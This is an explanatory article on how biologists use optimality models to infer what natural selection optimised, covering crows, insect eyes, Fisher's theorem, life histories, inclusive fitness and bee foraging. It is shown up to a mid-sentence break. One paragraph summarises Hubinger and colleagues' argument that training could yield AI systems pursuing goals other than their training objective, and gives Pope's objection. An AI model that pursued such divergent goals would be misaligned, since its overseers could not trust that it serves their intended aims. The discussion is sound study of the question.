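# Inferring what natural selection optimised: optimality models and how they are tested

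## What an optimality model is and how it is used to infer an objective

In evolutionary biology, an optimality model is a mathematical model that computes which of an organism's options best achieves a stated objective under a set of constraints. Biologists have built such models for foraging birds, growing bacteria, walking people and the layout of nervous systems. When the computed optimum is close to the trait they observe, they treat the match as evidence about why natural selection favoured that trait. Organisms had no designer whose intentions could settle the question, so biologists have to infer the objective from the trait and from what they know about the organism's circumstances.

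Natural selection occurs when individuals in a population vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. A moth that birds find slightly harder to spot is slightly more likely to survive, and its colouring spreads over many generations. An organism's fitness is its expected genetic contribution to later generations, though the exact measure depends on the population. Selection has no foresight, but many rounds of it can produce traits that resemble good engineering, so biologists use the mathematics of optimisation to study them. A population may not reach the best possible trait, because mutation supplies only some variants, environments change and chance plays a part.

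### Strategy set, currency and constraints

Northwestern crows open whelks, a kind of sea snail, by carrying them into the air and dropping them on rocks. In 1978 Reto Zach modelled how high a crow should fly before dropping a whelk, and his model has all the usual parts of an optimality model. The strategy set is the set of options open to the organism in the model, here the possible dropping heights. The currency is the measurable objective used in place of fitness, which is rarely practical to measure directly. Zach used the total height a crow must climb to open one whelk. The constraints are the limits the modeller assumes the organism cannot change. For the crow, the main one is the strength of the shell, which determines how many drops it takes to break a whelk from a given height.

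Whelks dropped from 3 metres or lower took so many drops to break that the crow's total climb was large. From 15 metres they broke after about as many drops as from 5 metres, so the crow gained nothing by climbing higher. In the model, the best height was 5 metres, and the crows' average was 5.2 metres. The quantity that a model maximises or minimises is its objective function, usually called a cost function if the model minimises it, as Zach's does.

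A biologist must be able to work out the currency without knowing which animals reproduce best, or the model could not predict anything. Pierce and Ollason (1987), critics of the approach, included this condition in their statement of the basic tenet of optimal foraging theory. According to that tenet, the strategies that maximise fitness will exist in nature and will also be optimal by criteria that one can evaluate without knowing the animals' fitness.

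The constraints matter just as much, because without them the ideal crow would open whelks without climbing at all and the ideal eye would be infinitely sharp. In *Optimization principles, revisited*, Bialek (2026) asks anyone who proposes that organisms maximise some quantity to define it precisely and explain why it cannot be arbitrarily large. "Best" in an optimality model therefore means best within the strategy set and under the stated constraints. It does not mean that every trait of every organism is optimal, although critics have often accused biologists of assuming this.

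### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Zach chose one currency and calculated a height from it. This is the forward problem, in which the optimal behaviour is computed from a known objective and known constraints. The inverse problem is to infer the objective, and sometimes the constraints, from observed behaviour. Banga and Sager (2024), in *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology*, write both problems in the same notation. Let *y* be a possible behaviour, *Y* the set of feasible behaviours and φ(*y*) the quantity to be minimised. The forward problem is to find the *y* in *Y* that minimises φ, and the inverse problem is to infer the unknown parts of φ and *Y* from observations of *y*. In their example, an engineer who wants to drive a car from A to B in minimal time can calculate when to accelerate, steer and change gear. A bystander who records only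 the car's position and speed can try to work out whether the driver is saving time or energy.

Biologists usually approach the inverse problem, inferring an objective from behaviour, by solving the forward problem for several candidate objectives. *Multi-objective analysis of computational models* (Doncieux, Liénard and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. Biologists start with an idealised model of the organism, generic enough to behave in many different ways, and propose several cost functions. They then optimise the model under each cost function and compare the resulting behaviours with the data. The cost function whose behaviour comes closest becomes the working hypothesis about what the organism optimises. Fitting a model's parameters to data minimises the mismatch with the data, whereas this procedure uses the data only at the end, to compare optima already computed. The paper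 cites applications to bone structure, bird migration and the placement of neurons.

The working hypothesis is only the best of the candidates the biologist considered. A poor match is ambiguous, since the cost function or the set of options in the model may be wrong. Doncieux and colleagues allow for this by describing the conclusions of such work as being about the search space as well as the objective.

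Optimality arguments in biology are much older than the procedure. Banga and Sager begin their history with the Roman scholar Varro, who conjectured that bees build hexagonal cells because they store honey with the least wax. Thomas Hales proved the mathematical claim in 1999. In the 1960s Nicolas Rashevsky proposed that organisms have the design that uses material and energy most economically for the functions they perform. By the 1970s researchers were applying optimal control, the mathematics of finding the best course of action over time, to animal behaviour. McFarland (1977), in *Decision making in animals*, argued that one can formulate an animal's optimal strategy mathematically, such as when to feed, court or sleep, and compare it with what the animal does. He applied the method to the mating behaviour of newts. According to Banga and Sager, McFarland also recognised the value of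 working backwards from behaviour presumed to be optimal to the unknown objective function, which he called "reverse optimization". The idea spread slowly. In molecular biology, by their account, researchers traditionally found cost functions by trial and error, guessing an objective, modelling it, running an experiment and guessing again.

### Barlow's insect eye

Horace Barlow's 1952 account of the insect eye is a classic optimality model, and it is simple enough to work through in full. Most insects have compound eyes, made up of many small units. In the apposition eye, the type common among day-flying insects, each unit has its own lens and light receptors and contributes one pixel to the image. Barlow considered how wide each lens should be for the eye to resolve the finest possible detail.

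In this model, the head is a sphere of radius *R*, covered in lenses of width *d*. Neighbouring lenses point in directions about *d/R* radians apart, and this angle is the size of a pixel, so wider lenses give a coarser image. But narrower lenses give a blurrier one, because light spreads when it passes through a small opening (diffraction). The blur covers an angle of about *λ/d*, where *λ* is the wavelength of the light. The strategy set is the range of lens widths, the objective is the finest angular resolution, and the constraints are the size of the head, the physics of diffraction and the rule of one lens per pixel.

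To find the optimum, add the two angles and look for the width that makes the total smallest:

total ≈ *d/R* + *λ/d*

The total stops falling and starts rising where 1/*R* = *λ/d*², which gives

*d* ≈ √(*λR*)

At this width the pixel and the blur are the same size. Adding the squares of the two angles instead gives the same best width. For light with a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres and a head with a radius of 1 millimetre, the best lens is about 22 micrometres wide, and each pixel covers about 1.3 degrees. On the same head, a 10-micrometre lens would blur the image over nearly 3 degrees, and a 50-micrometre lens would give pixels of nearly 3 degrees.

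The formula also predicts how lens width varies across species. Since the wavelength of light is much the same for all of them, lens width should grow with the square root of head radius, so an insect with four times the head radius should have lenses twice as wide. If lenses grew in proportion to the head, they would be four times as wide, and if all insects had the same standard lens, the width would not change. Barlow measured insects with heads of various sizes from the natural history museum at Cambridge and found the square-root relation. Bialek, who retells the story, adds that Richard Feynman later made the same argument in his physics lectures for a single species of bee, and that the formula gave its lens width to within about 10%. Neither test adjusted a parameter to improve the fit, so although the theory is rough, the agreement is more impressive than a fitted curve would be.

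Some eyes fit the model less well. The fit can be measured by the eye parameter, which is the lens width multiplied by the angle between neighbouring lines of sight. In Barlow's rough model, the optimal value equals the wavelength of light, about 0.5 micrometres; a stricter treatment of sampling puts the limit at about 0.29. Larger values mean that the pixels are coarser than diffraction requires. Heras and Laughlin (2026), in *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, gathered published measurements for 12 eye regions in seven species of fly. Only the high-resolution zone of a small robber fly, at 0.37, came close to the limit. The other 11 regions had values between 0.65 and 1.4.

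These eyes are used in daylight, so darkness cannot be the reason. Bialek points out that an insect's acrobatic flight blurs the image it sees, so finer pixels would not help. Heras and Laughlin instead tried maximising the information an eye can capture per second with a given amount of resources, allowing for motion and for noise in the receptors. Their optimal eyes had parameters between 0.65 and 0.89, which is closer to the flies' values than the parameter for maximum sharpness, but still too low for most of the regions measured.

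### The same eye in dim light

Now suppose that the eye's task is to catch photons at night. Taken alone, this objective would favour a single enormous lens, so a sensible version asks for the sharpest image in which every pixel still receives enough light to give a usable signal. Kelber and Somanathan (2019), in *Spatial Vision and Visually Guided Behavior in Apidae*, give the standard formula for the sensitivity of such an eye. The light that a receptor catches from a broad scene rises with the square of the lens diameter and with the square of the acceptance angle, which is the width of the patch of the world from which the receptor collects light. In Barlow's geometry that angle is about *d/R*, and so the catch per pixel goes up with the fourth power of lens width:

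light per pixel ∝ brightness × *d*⁴/*R*²

Widening the lens from 22 to 45 micrometres brings in 16 times as much light but makes the pixels twice as coarse. An insect whose surroundings are 16 times too dim for the 22-micrometre lens should therefore have the 45-micrometre one. The two objectives predict different lens widths for the same head, so the width of a lens is evidence about what the eye is for.

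Comparing insects with different head sizes would not have separated the objectives, because the second formula also makes lens width proportional to the square root of *R* if the required catch and the brightness are fixed. A collection of night-flying insects could give a graph with the same slope as Barlow's, but higher up. Separating the objectives requires either the absolute width of the lenses or a comparison between insects that are active at different light levels.

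Kelber and Somanathan report that bee species with larger lenses fly in dimmer light. Among stingless bees, Streinzer, Huber and Spaethe (2016), in *Body size limits dim-light foraging activity in stingless bees*, found that the largest species are active at light levels like those of a full moon, while the smallest need light a few orders of magnitude brighter. Large bees have large lenses anyway, so comparing bees of similar size is more informative. The carpenter bee *Xylocopa tranquebarica*, which can forage on moonless nights, is slightly smaller than its day-flying relative *X. leucothorax*, but its largest lenses are wider, at about 39 micrometres compared with 34.

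The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small. In Kelber and Somanathan's compiled measurements, the nocturnal bee's eye is 27 times as sensitive, but its wider lenses account for only about a quarter more light. Most of the rest comes from the acceptance angle, which is 2.7 degrees instead of 0.8. The model's strategy set was too narrow, because Barlow tied that angle to the width of the lens, and in the bee the angle has widened much more than the lens. The nocturnal sweat bee *Megalopta genalis* has very large lenses and unusually wide receptors, but according to *Flight control and landing precision in the nocturnal bee Megalopta is robust*, even these do not catch enough light for it to find its nest under the rainforest canopy. Its nervous system probably also pools signals from neighbouring units, which a model of lenses alone leaves out.

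Very wide lenses on a small head are good evidence that an animal lives in dim light, but ordinary lenses are poor evidence that it doesn't. *Hornets Can Fly at Night without Obvious Adaptations of Eyes and Ocelli* reports that the European hornet flies at night with eyes about as sensitive as a honeybee's.

A model with the wrong constraint can lead a biologist to infer the wrong objective. The Australian Bogong moth migrates at night, but *The visual system of a nocturnal long-distance migrant, the Australian Bogong moth* reports an eye radius of 969 micrometres and lenses 22 micrometres wide, which for an eye of that radius is almost exactly Barlow's optimum for sharp vision in daylight. A biologist who had only those two numbers would conclude that the moth flies by day. The mistake would be to assume one lens per pixel, which holds for a bee but not for the moth. The moth has a superposition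 eye, in which many lenses direct light onto the same receptor, so the light available to each pixel does not depend on the width of a single lens.

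## What natural selection maximises, what a model maximises and what the organism pursues

Biologists use the word "objective" for three different things, and Zach's crows illustrate all three. The model's currency is the total height a crow climbs to open a whelk. Natural selection acts on fitness, which climbing affects only because a crow that wastes energy is likely to raise fewer chicks or die sooner. The crow itself may be guided only by hunger and a learned habit of rising to a certain height before letting go.

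A close match between the crows' behaviour and the model's optimum therefore does not show whether selection maximises anything for which the height climbed could be a proxy, or whether the crow is trying to climb as little as possible.

### Fisher's theorem

Selection behaves most like an optimiser when each type of organism has a fixed growth rate. Suppose that two strains of bacteria each make up half of a culture, and that one grows at a rate of 1.0 per hour and the other at 0.8. The mean growth rate is 0.9. The faster strain gains ground, and by the time it makes up nine-tenths of the culture the mean is 0.98. Otwinowski, LaMont and Nourmohammad (2020), in *Information-Geometric Optimization with Natural Selection*, write the change in the frequency *p*ᵢ of a type with growth rate *f*ᵢ as

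d*p*ᵢ/d*t* = *p*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*)

where *F* is the mean growth rate. Multiplying both sides by *f*ᵢ and adding up over all the types gives the change in the mean:

d*F*/d*t* = Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*) = variance of *f*

The mean growth rate rises at a rate equal to the variance in growth rate. In the culture, the variance is 0.01 at the start and 0.0036 when the faster strain makes up nine-tenths of the population. When only the faster strain is left, the variance is zero and the mean stops rising at 1.0, the highest value available.

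In 1930 Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, stated a similar result for sexual populations and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, a population's mean fitness increases at a rate equal to its additive genetic variance in fitness, which is the part of the variance that comes from the separate effects of genes and not from their interactions. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to guarantee that selection never lowers mean fitness.

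Natural selection is not guaranteed to increase a population's mean fitness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, reviews several models in which selection alone reduces it. In a model Patrick Moran published in 1964, fitness depends on two genes, and the population settles far from any peak in mean fitness. This happens because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so a gene that helps a parent can harm offspring that inherit it alongside different genes. Fisher himself constructed an example of declining mean fitness in 1941.

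George Price worked out in 1972 how Fisher could have believed both things. The theorem concerns only part of the change in mean fitness. It depends on the average effect of an allele (a variant of a gene), which is roughly the change in fitness one would expect from adding a copy of that allele to an individual picked at random. If allele *i* has frequency *P*ᵢ and average effect *β*ᵢ, mean fitness is 2Σ*P*ᵢ*β*ᵢ, because each individual has two copies of the gene. From one generation to the next, both the frequencies and the average effects can change. Fisher's partial change holds the effects at their old values and counts only the change in frequencies:

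partial change = 2Σ(*P*ᵢ′ − *P*ᵢ)*β*ᵢ = additive genetic variance / mean fitness

Natural selection can lower a population's mean fitness, as a hypothetical plant species shows. For simplicity, each plant carries only one copy of each gene. Tall plants always have a fitness 0.1 higher than short ones, but they also shade all the plants, which lowers the fitness of both types. When a fraction *p* of the plants are tall, short plants have a fitness of 1 − 0.3*p* and tall plants 1.1 − 0.3*p*, so the mean is 1 − 0.2*p*. Selection favours tallness at every frequency, and as tallness spreads through the whole population, mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.8.

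When half of the plants are tall, one generation of selection raises the tall fraction by about 0.028. At an advantage of 0.1 per tall plant, this adds 0.0028 to mean fitness, which equals the variance in fitness (0.0025) divided by the mean (0.9), as the theorem requires. But the extra shade lowers mean fitness by 0.0083, so the net change is a drop of about 0.0056.

Fisher would have counted the shade as a deterioration of the environment. Some theorists, including Alan Grafen, still treat the partial change as the part of the total change due to natural selection. Birch disagrees, because selection can change the average effects as well as the frequencies, and in the plant example it caused the shade as well as the height. Samir Okasha, another philosopher, suggested that the theorem gives the change due to selection acting in a constant environment. Birch replies that this helps very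 little, because if genes interact, or if fitness depends on how common each type is, selection cannot act without changing the "environment" in the required sense. The plant example supports Birch, since the gain of 0.0028 is calculated correctly but does not occur in any generation.

### Crowding decides which quantity selection maximises

Mean fitness is a poor candidate for the quantity that selection maximises, so theorists often ask instead which types can invade which others. In *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008) define the fitness of a type *X* as its long-run average growth rate, *ρ*(*X*, *E*), in an environment *E*. The environment includes everything outside the individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its species. As a population grows, crowding increases until each individual, on average, only replaces itself,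 and the common type's growth rate is then zero. A rare new type spreads if its growth rate is above zero in the environment that the common type has created.

This notation resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature on life histories, the schedules by which organisms grow, breed and die. Biologists often write that selection maximises an organism's lifetime output of offspring, but also that this output must equal one in a stable population. (In a sexual species, each parent gets credit for half of each offspring.) Both statements can be true because the common type has an output of one in the crowded environment it creates, and a mutant with a higher output in that same environment will replace it.

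An alternative to lifetime output is the growth rate that a population of the type would have without crowding. The two measures can rank types differently. Suppose that an organism with strategy A has 2 offspring at age 1 and then dies, while one with strategy B has 3.6 offspring at age 2 and then dies. Offspring are copies of their parent. B has the higher lifetime output, but A has the higher growth rate, ln 2 = 0.693 per year compared with (ln 3.6)/2 = 0.640, since after two years one A has 4 descendants and one B has 3.6.

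Suppose crowding kills newborns, and the same fraction survive whichever strategy they have. A population of A stops growing when half of the newborns survive. A rare B in this population leaves 3.6 × 0.5 = 1.8 surviving offspring, so B spreads. As it takes over, crowding gets worse until only 28% of newborns survive. An A then leaves only 2 × 0.28 = 0.56 surviving offspring, so A dies out.

Now suppose that crowding adds the same death rate *m* at every age. This time A wins, although neither strategy has changed. The chance of living to age 1 is e^(−*m*) and to age 2 is e^(−2*m*), so B is exposed to the extra danger for twice as long. A population of A stops growing when *m* reaches 0.693, at which point a quarter of individuals would survive two years. A rare B then leaves 3.6 × 0.25 = 0.9 offspring and disappears. If B is there first, *m* settles at 0.640, and a rare A leaves 1.05 offspring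 and spreads.

Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, gave the general result that selection may maximise lifetime output, growth rate or one of many other quantities, depending on how crowding limits the population. Biologists therefore have to specify the form of crowding before they can say which. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) believe that this was the first paper to show how whether selection maximises lifetime output or growth rate depends on the form of crowding.

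Metz and colleagues then worked out when selection maximises anything at all. There must be a function *ψ* that depends only on the type and a function *φ* that depends only on the environment, such that

sign of *ρ*(*X*, *E*) = sign of [*ψ*(*X*) + *φ*(*E*)]

Selection then favours the type with the highest *ψ*. When crowding kills newborns, *ψ* is the logarithm of lifetime output and *φ* is the logarithm of the fraction that survive. When it adds an equal death rate, *ψ* is the uncrowded growth rate and *φ* is −*m*. In both cases the winner is the type that can persist in the worst conditions. B wins in the first case because it can persist with 28% of newborns surviving, while A needs 50%. A wins in the second because it can tolerate an added death rate of 0.693, compared with 0.640 for B. Metz and colleagues prove that wherever selection maximises some property of organisms, it also minimises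 some measure of the quality of their environment.

If no such pair of functions exists, there is no quantity for selection to maximise. One way to check is to see which types can invade which. If selection maximises a quantity and type 2 can invade type 1, then type 1 cannot invade type 2, and any type 3 that can invade type 2 can also invade type 1. Side-blotched lizards in California fail this test. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that orange-throated males, which hold large territories, outcompete blue-throated males, which guard their mates closely. Blue males keep out yellow-throated males, which sneak matings, but yellow males do well among orange males, whose territories are too large to guard. Each type becomes common in turn, and no score could rank the three from worst to best.

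Even when there is a maximum, small differences in the form of crowding can move it a long way. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (1996), in *When Does Evolution Optimize?*, modelled an organism that matures at age *T* and from then on has offspring at a rate of *T* − 1, so an individual that matures later breeds faster. Juveniles and adults each have their own death rate. If the juvenile rate is 0.25 and the adult rate 0.5, the equations give these optima:

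| What crowding does | Best age at maturity |
|---|---|
| Divides every individual's birth rate by the same factor | 5.0 |
| Adds the same amount to juvenile and adult death rates | 3.6 |
| Adds to the juvenile death rate only | 3.2 |

In the last row, the added danger lasts for the whole juvenile period, so an individual that matures late has to survive more of it. This is why the result differs from that of A and B, where crowding killed a share of the newborns once and those deaths favoured the late breeder.

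A biologist who assumed that selection maximises growth rate and found animals maturing at age 5.0 would wrongly conclude that the model of the trade-off had failed, or that selection had not produced the best age. Comparing populations with different adult death rates could help. If crowding kills juveniles, the best age rises from about 2.4 to 3.2 when the adult death rate doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, whereas it does not depend on that rate if crowding reduces birth rates.

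By the same mathematics, a currency can stand in for fitness only if having more of it increases fitness in every environment that the population can create. Metz and colleagues note that biologists rarely mention this condition. In one of their examples, birds compete for a limited number of nest sites, allotted by lottery among those that survived the winter. Birds that fail to get a site drop out. The number of young depends on how well the parent gathers energy. If most pairs raise 2 young and a rare type raises 2.5, the rare type multiplies by (1 + 2.5)/(1 + 2) = 1.17 each year, however many sites there are. Energy gathering is therefore a safe currency for these birds, but it would not be if the best foragers tended to lose the lottery. Biologists who use energetic efficiency as a currency for honeybees, or height climbed for crows, rely on a similar assumption.

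Metz and colleagues conclude that optimisation principles are much rarer in nature than in the literature, and they suspect that modellers, knowingly or not, have built models that have them. They infer the rarity in nature from how restrictive the mathematical condition is, and did not measure how often natural populations meet it.

### The equal sex ratio

Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are, as with the lizards. Such selection can still lead to a stable outcome. The classic example is Fisher's explanation of why most species have about as many males as females.

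Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have as many offspring as the females. Imagine a population of 20 males and 80 females that produces 160 young. The average male has 8 offspring and the average female has 2, so a mother with ten sons can expect 80 grandchildren, while a mother with ten daughters can expect 20. Genes that cause mothers to have more sons will spread, but the advantage of having sons shrinks as males become more common and disappears when the sexes are equally common. If males become the majority, mothers with more daughters can expect more grandchildren. When one sex takes more resources to raise than the other, the argument applies to the total resources parents devote to each sex instead of the numbers.

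Equal numbers of males and females do not usually maximise population growth. In a species where one male can fertilise many females and males provide no care for the young, a population of 10 males and 90 females produces 1.8 times as many offspring as one with 50 of each. Selection still moves the population towards equal numbers, because genes for having sons spread when males are scarce.

Once a population has equal numbers of males and females, a son gives a mother as many grandchildren, on average, as a daughter does. An even mix then gives her no advantage, and a mother with ten sons does as well as a mother with five of each. The equal ratio is stable because if one sex becomes rarer, its members produce more offspring on average. The argument therefore predicts the sex ratio of the population much better than the ratio in any one family.

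In 1973 John Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives cannot invade once almost the whole population has adopted it. To find such a strategy, a modeller works out the best option in each possible environment and the environment that each option would create if the whole population adopted it. A stable strategy has to be a best option in the environment it creates. Birch accepts this as a meaningful kind of maximisation, in which each organism does as well as it can given what the others are doing, even if the population's mean fitness is far below its maximum.

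A 50:50 sex ratio results from competition between mothers and depends on how their sons compete for mates, so a biologist could not infer the objective behind it by asking what the population was maximising. Fisher assumed that sons compete for mates across the whole population. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete with one another, so selection favours a surplus of daughters.

### Inclusive fitness and organisms as agents

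Researchers who study animal behaviour usually assume that individual organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise their own fitness. They seldom claim that selection maximises the mean fitness of a population. Birch distinguishes four claims, according to whether they concern the mean or individuals, and whether they concern where evolution stops or the direction in which it moves. An optimality model depends mostly on the claim that, when evolution stops, individuals have the best of the options available to them.

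Many animals help others to breed, so counting an individual's own offspring is not enough. In 1964 William Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness as the quantity animals appear to maximise. An organism's inclusive fitness counts the effects of its actions on its own reproduction and on that of others, with each effect on another individual multiplied by their relatedness. It excludes any offspring the organism has only because others helped it. Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own so that its full sister, related to it by one half, can raise three more. The bird's inclusive fitness changes by 3 × ½ − 1 = +0.5, so genes for such help can spread.

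Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, gave the first fully explicit argument for this view. He described an organism's situation as an optimisation problem and linked the solutions to a standard equation for changes in gene frequencies. Broadly, he found that selection changes gene frequencies in the direction of higher inclusive fitness. He also found that if a population is at a genetic equilibrium and no feasible mutation could spread, each member acts to maximise its inclusive fitness. Mean fitness need not be at a maximum. Grafen thinks biologists resisted earlier versions of the idea largely because they thought it was a claim about mean fitness.

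The proof needs strong assumptions. The effects of different individuals on one animal's reproduction must add up, so that the value of one helper does not depend on what another does. An action's effects must depend only on the individual that performs it, and all individuals must face the same set of problems. Fitness must not depend on how common each type is, so the proof does not cover the lizards or the sex ratio. Andy Gardner and John Welch later suggested treating the current mix of types as part of the environment. This restores an optimum, but one that can change every generation.

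Birch's main objection is to the step from optimal behaviour to a stable population, because either can occur without the other. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant are resistant to malaria, those with two copies have sickle-cell anaemia, and those with none are unprotected. Where malaria is common, the population settles into a stable mixture in which many people do not have the best available phenotype (set of observable traits). If everyone instead had one copy, they would all have the best phenotype, but the population would not be stable, because on average half of their children would have either two copies or none. Grafen has discussed such cases and does not regard them as counterexamples to his proofs. Birch agrees, but concludes that the proofs do not show that evolution tends to arrive at the optimum, which is what biologists need. The proofs would also hold for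 a population that cycled like the lizards.

In 1996 Peter Hammerstein offered a different defence of optimality, comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. It makes temporary stops, which depend on the details of the population's genetics, before reaching a final stop where no mutant can do better. The sickle-cell mixture would be a temporary stop, since a mutation might one day provide resistance to malaria without the anaemia. Grafen cannot use this argument, because his model assumes no mutation. A population also reaches the final stop only if suitable mutations occur and the environment stays the same for long enough, which no theorem can establish. Birch recommends identifying the conditions under which selection leads to optimal traits, then checking whether they held in the history of the trait being studied.

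Most optimality studies do not meet this standard, but it suits the inverse problem well. Explaining why crows drop whelks from 5 metres requires that the dropping height was free to evolve, or that crows could learn it, under conditions like those in the model. It does not require selection to maximise fitness in every species.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha asked the more basic question of when it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal. His main condition is unity of purpose, meaning that the organism's traits have evolved to serve the same overall goal. Most organisms come close to meeting it, because most of their genes can reach the next generation only if the whole organism reproduces. In house mice, however, a stretch of chromosome known as the *t* haplotype impairs sperm that lack it, so a male with one copy passes it to most of his offspring,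 although males with two copies are sterile. A mouse that carries it has some traits that serve the *t* haplotype and others that serve the rest of its genes, and no single goal explains both.

Grafen allows for some conflicts of this kind by grouping genes that share a pattern of inheritance. Human genes follow at least four patterns, because the X chromosome, the Y chromosome and the mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing structures) are each inherited differently from the other chromosomes. Only mothers pass on mitochondria, so a son's reproduction does not directly spread a mitochondrial gene, and a daughter's does not spread a gene on the Y chromosome. In Grafen's account, an organism's behaviour results from the combined selection on all these groups, which may favour different behaviour in each.

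Okasha and Johannes Martens also studied social encounters in which the effects of behaviour do not add up. If two animals can drive off a predator together but neither can do so alone, the value of one animal's help depends on what the other does. Okasha and Martens found that individuals in such cases need not evolve to behave as if maximising inclusive fitness. Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, describes theirs as a local approach and compares its usefulness with that of global ones. Theorists broadly agree that organisms behave approximately as if maximising inclusive fitness when selection acts on small differences. A biologist therefore has better grounds for using inclusive fitness to study a trait that evolved in small steps than to study a cooperative hunt that fails if one animal defects.

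### What the organism pursues

Even when a biologist can treat an organism as if it were maximising something, its mechanisms may be responding to something else. In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had begun its migration on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes, which operate during the bird's life, were the shortening days that had made it ready to migrate and a mass of cold air that passed over that night. The ultimate cause was that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so ancestors that left in time had more descendants. An optimality model of migration addresses the ultimate cause, and it might predict the right date without mentioning day length.

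John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in the early 1990s that organisms execute adaptations rather than pursue fitness. If men pursued genetic descendants as such, they would compete to donate to sperm banks, which they don't. An animal cannot observe how many great-grandchildren an action will bring, so selection could only favour mechanisms that respond to something detectable, such as sweetness or warmth, that was correlated with fitness in its ancestors' environments. People enjoy sugar because it was once a sign of nourishing food, and they still enjoy it when it is making them ill.

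Evan Hubinger and colleagues used this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They described evolution as an optimiser that selected for fitness and produced humans, who are optimisers with other goals, and warned that training could likewise produce AI systems whose goals differ from the objective used to train them. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that evolution is a poor guide to what training will produce. He argues that evolution shaped people's genes, which only set up the learning that gives them their values, whereas training adjusts an AI system's network directly.

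The view that animals execute adaptations predicts, as the alternative does not, that an animal relying on a cue will keep following it when it is no longer linked to fitness, even if the result is disastrous. Sea turtle hatchlings do this. They dig out of the sand, usually at night, and crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon and away from tall dark shapes. On a natural beach this takes them to the sea, because the sky over the water is brighter than the dunes. On a beach with street lamps or hotels behind it, many crawl inland and die of exhaustion or dehydration, or are killed by predators or cars.

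Biologists often call this an ecological trap. Strictly, the term means a habitat that animals prefer even though they survive or reproduce less well there than in others they could have chosen. Mayflies fit that definition more closely. They find water by the polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt roads reflect light in a similar way, and György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported in 1998 that mayflies also lay their eggs on these roads, where the eggs die.

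Observers have seen sea turtle hatchlings that had already reached the surf leave it and crawl towards lights on land. This is much easier to explain if the hatchlings are following the light than if they have the goal of reaching the sea. A fatal mistake on the beach does not by itself show that a hatchling lacks that goal, because it might have mistaken a hotel for the moonlit horizon. But a hatchling with that goal ought to correct the mistake once it is in the water.

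On a dark beach, a hatchling heading for the sea leaves the same tracks as one heading for the brightest horizon. The lamps separate the two possibilities, as a good experiment would, but they reveal only what the hatchling responds to. A biologist who knew nothing about dark beaches might conclude from the tracks that selection had favoured the crawl because it took hatchlings to car parks. Working out what selection favoured requires studying the behaviour in conditions like those in which it evolved, although changing those conditions often helps to show what the animal is pursuing.

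Some animals do have goals in a stronger sense, and experiments can detect them. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, they then made some of the rats ill after eating the pellets, so that these rats no longer wanted them. When these rats had access to the lever again, they pressed it less than the others did, although it now delivered nothing and had never given them a pellet they disliked. They must have connected pressing with the pellets and taken into account that they no longer wanted them. Their goal was food, and explaining their behaviour does not require them to have pursued fitness as well.

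In a further experiment, published in 1982, Adams found that the effect disappeared after much longer training. Rats that had pressed the lever many more times had acquired a habit, and they pressed it about as often whether or not the pellets had made them ill. During training, both these rats and those trained for less time had pressed a lever and eaten the pellets, and a model that maximised food per minute could have fitted both groups.

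## Telling rival currencies apart in foraging and migrating animals

A forager might maximise the food it gets per minute or per unit of energy it spends. To find out which currency fits better, a biologist needs a situation where the two predict different behaviour from an animal with the same options and constraints. The predictions also have to differ by more than the errors in measuring the behaviour and estimating the time and energy it takes.

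Many experiments cannot tell rival currencies apart. A leading textbook cited four studies of bumblebees, published between 1979 and 1982, as examples of animals maximising the rate at which they gain energy. Charlton and Houston (2010), in *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, recalculated the predictions using efficiency, the energy gained per unit of energy spent, and found that they fitted the data just as well. In one study, bees worked their way up the flowers of a foxglove, where the upper flowers hold less nectar. Maximising rate predicted that they would leave after the fourth flower, and maximising efficiency after the fifth. On average they left after 4.55. In another study, the bee should have stayed on a plant if the first flower held more than 0.25 microlitres of nectar under one currency, or 0.19 under the other. The experimental flowers held 0, 0.5 or 1.5 microlitres,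 so both currencies predicted the same response to every flower.

### Honeybees that leave before they are full

Honeybees carry nectar home in the crop, an expandable part of the gut, and they often leave with it partly empty even when the source is still supplying nectar. In the simplest models of maximising energy per minute, which ignore the cost of flight, a bee should stay at such a source until it is full. Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, added the cost of carrying the nectar and compared two currencies:

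net rate = (*G* − *C*)/*T*

efficiency = (*G* − *C*)/*C*

Here *G* is the energy in the nectar a bee collects on one round trip, *C* is the energy it spends and *T* is the time the trip takes, including unloading in the hive.

An empty bee weighs about 70 milligrams. A loaded bee needs more lift, and the researchers estimated from earlier measurements that each extra milligram increases the energy used in flight by about 1%. The bee carries the nectar from each flower on every later flight, so the total extra energy used to carry nectar between flowers rises roughly with the square of the number of flowers visited.

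The researchers marked twelve bees and trained them to feed at three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. Each flower held a microlitre of sugar solution and was refilled after every visit. The researchers used a sliding lid over the flowers to control how long a bee had to fly before it could land again. This time averaged from about 4 to 50 seconds, depending on the bee. Each bee made eight trips, and they analysed the last four.

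With 20 seconds between flowers and the average values for the other quantities, the energy cost in joules of a trip with *N* visits is about

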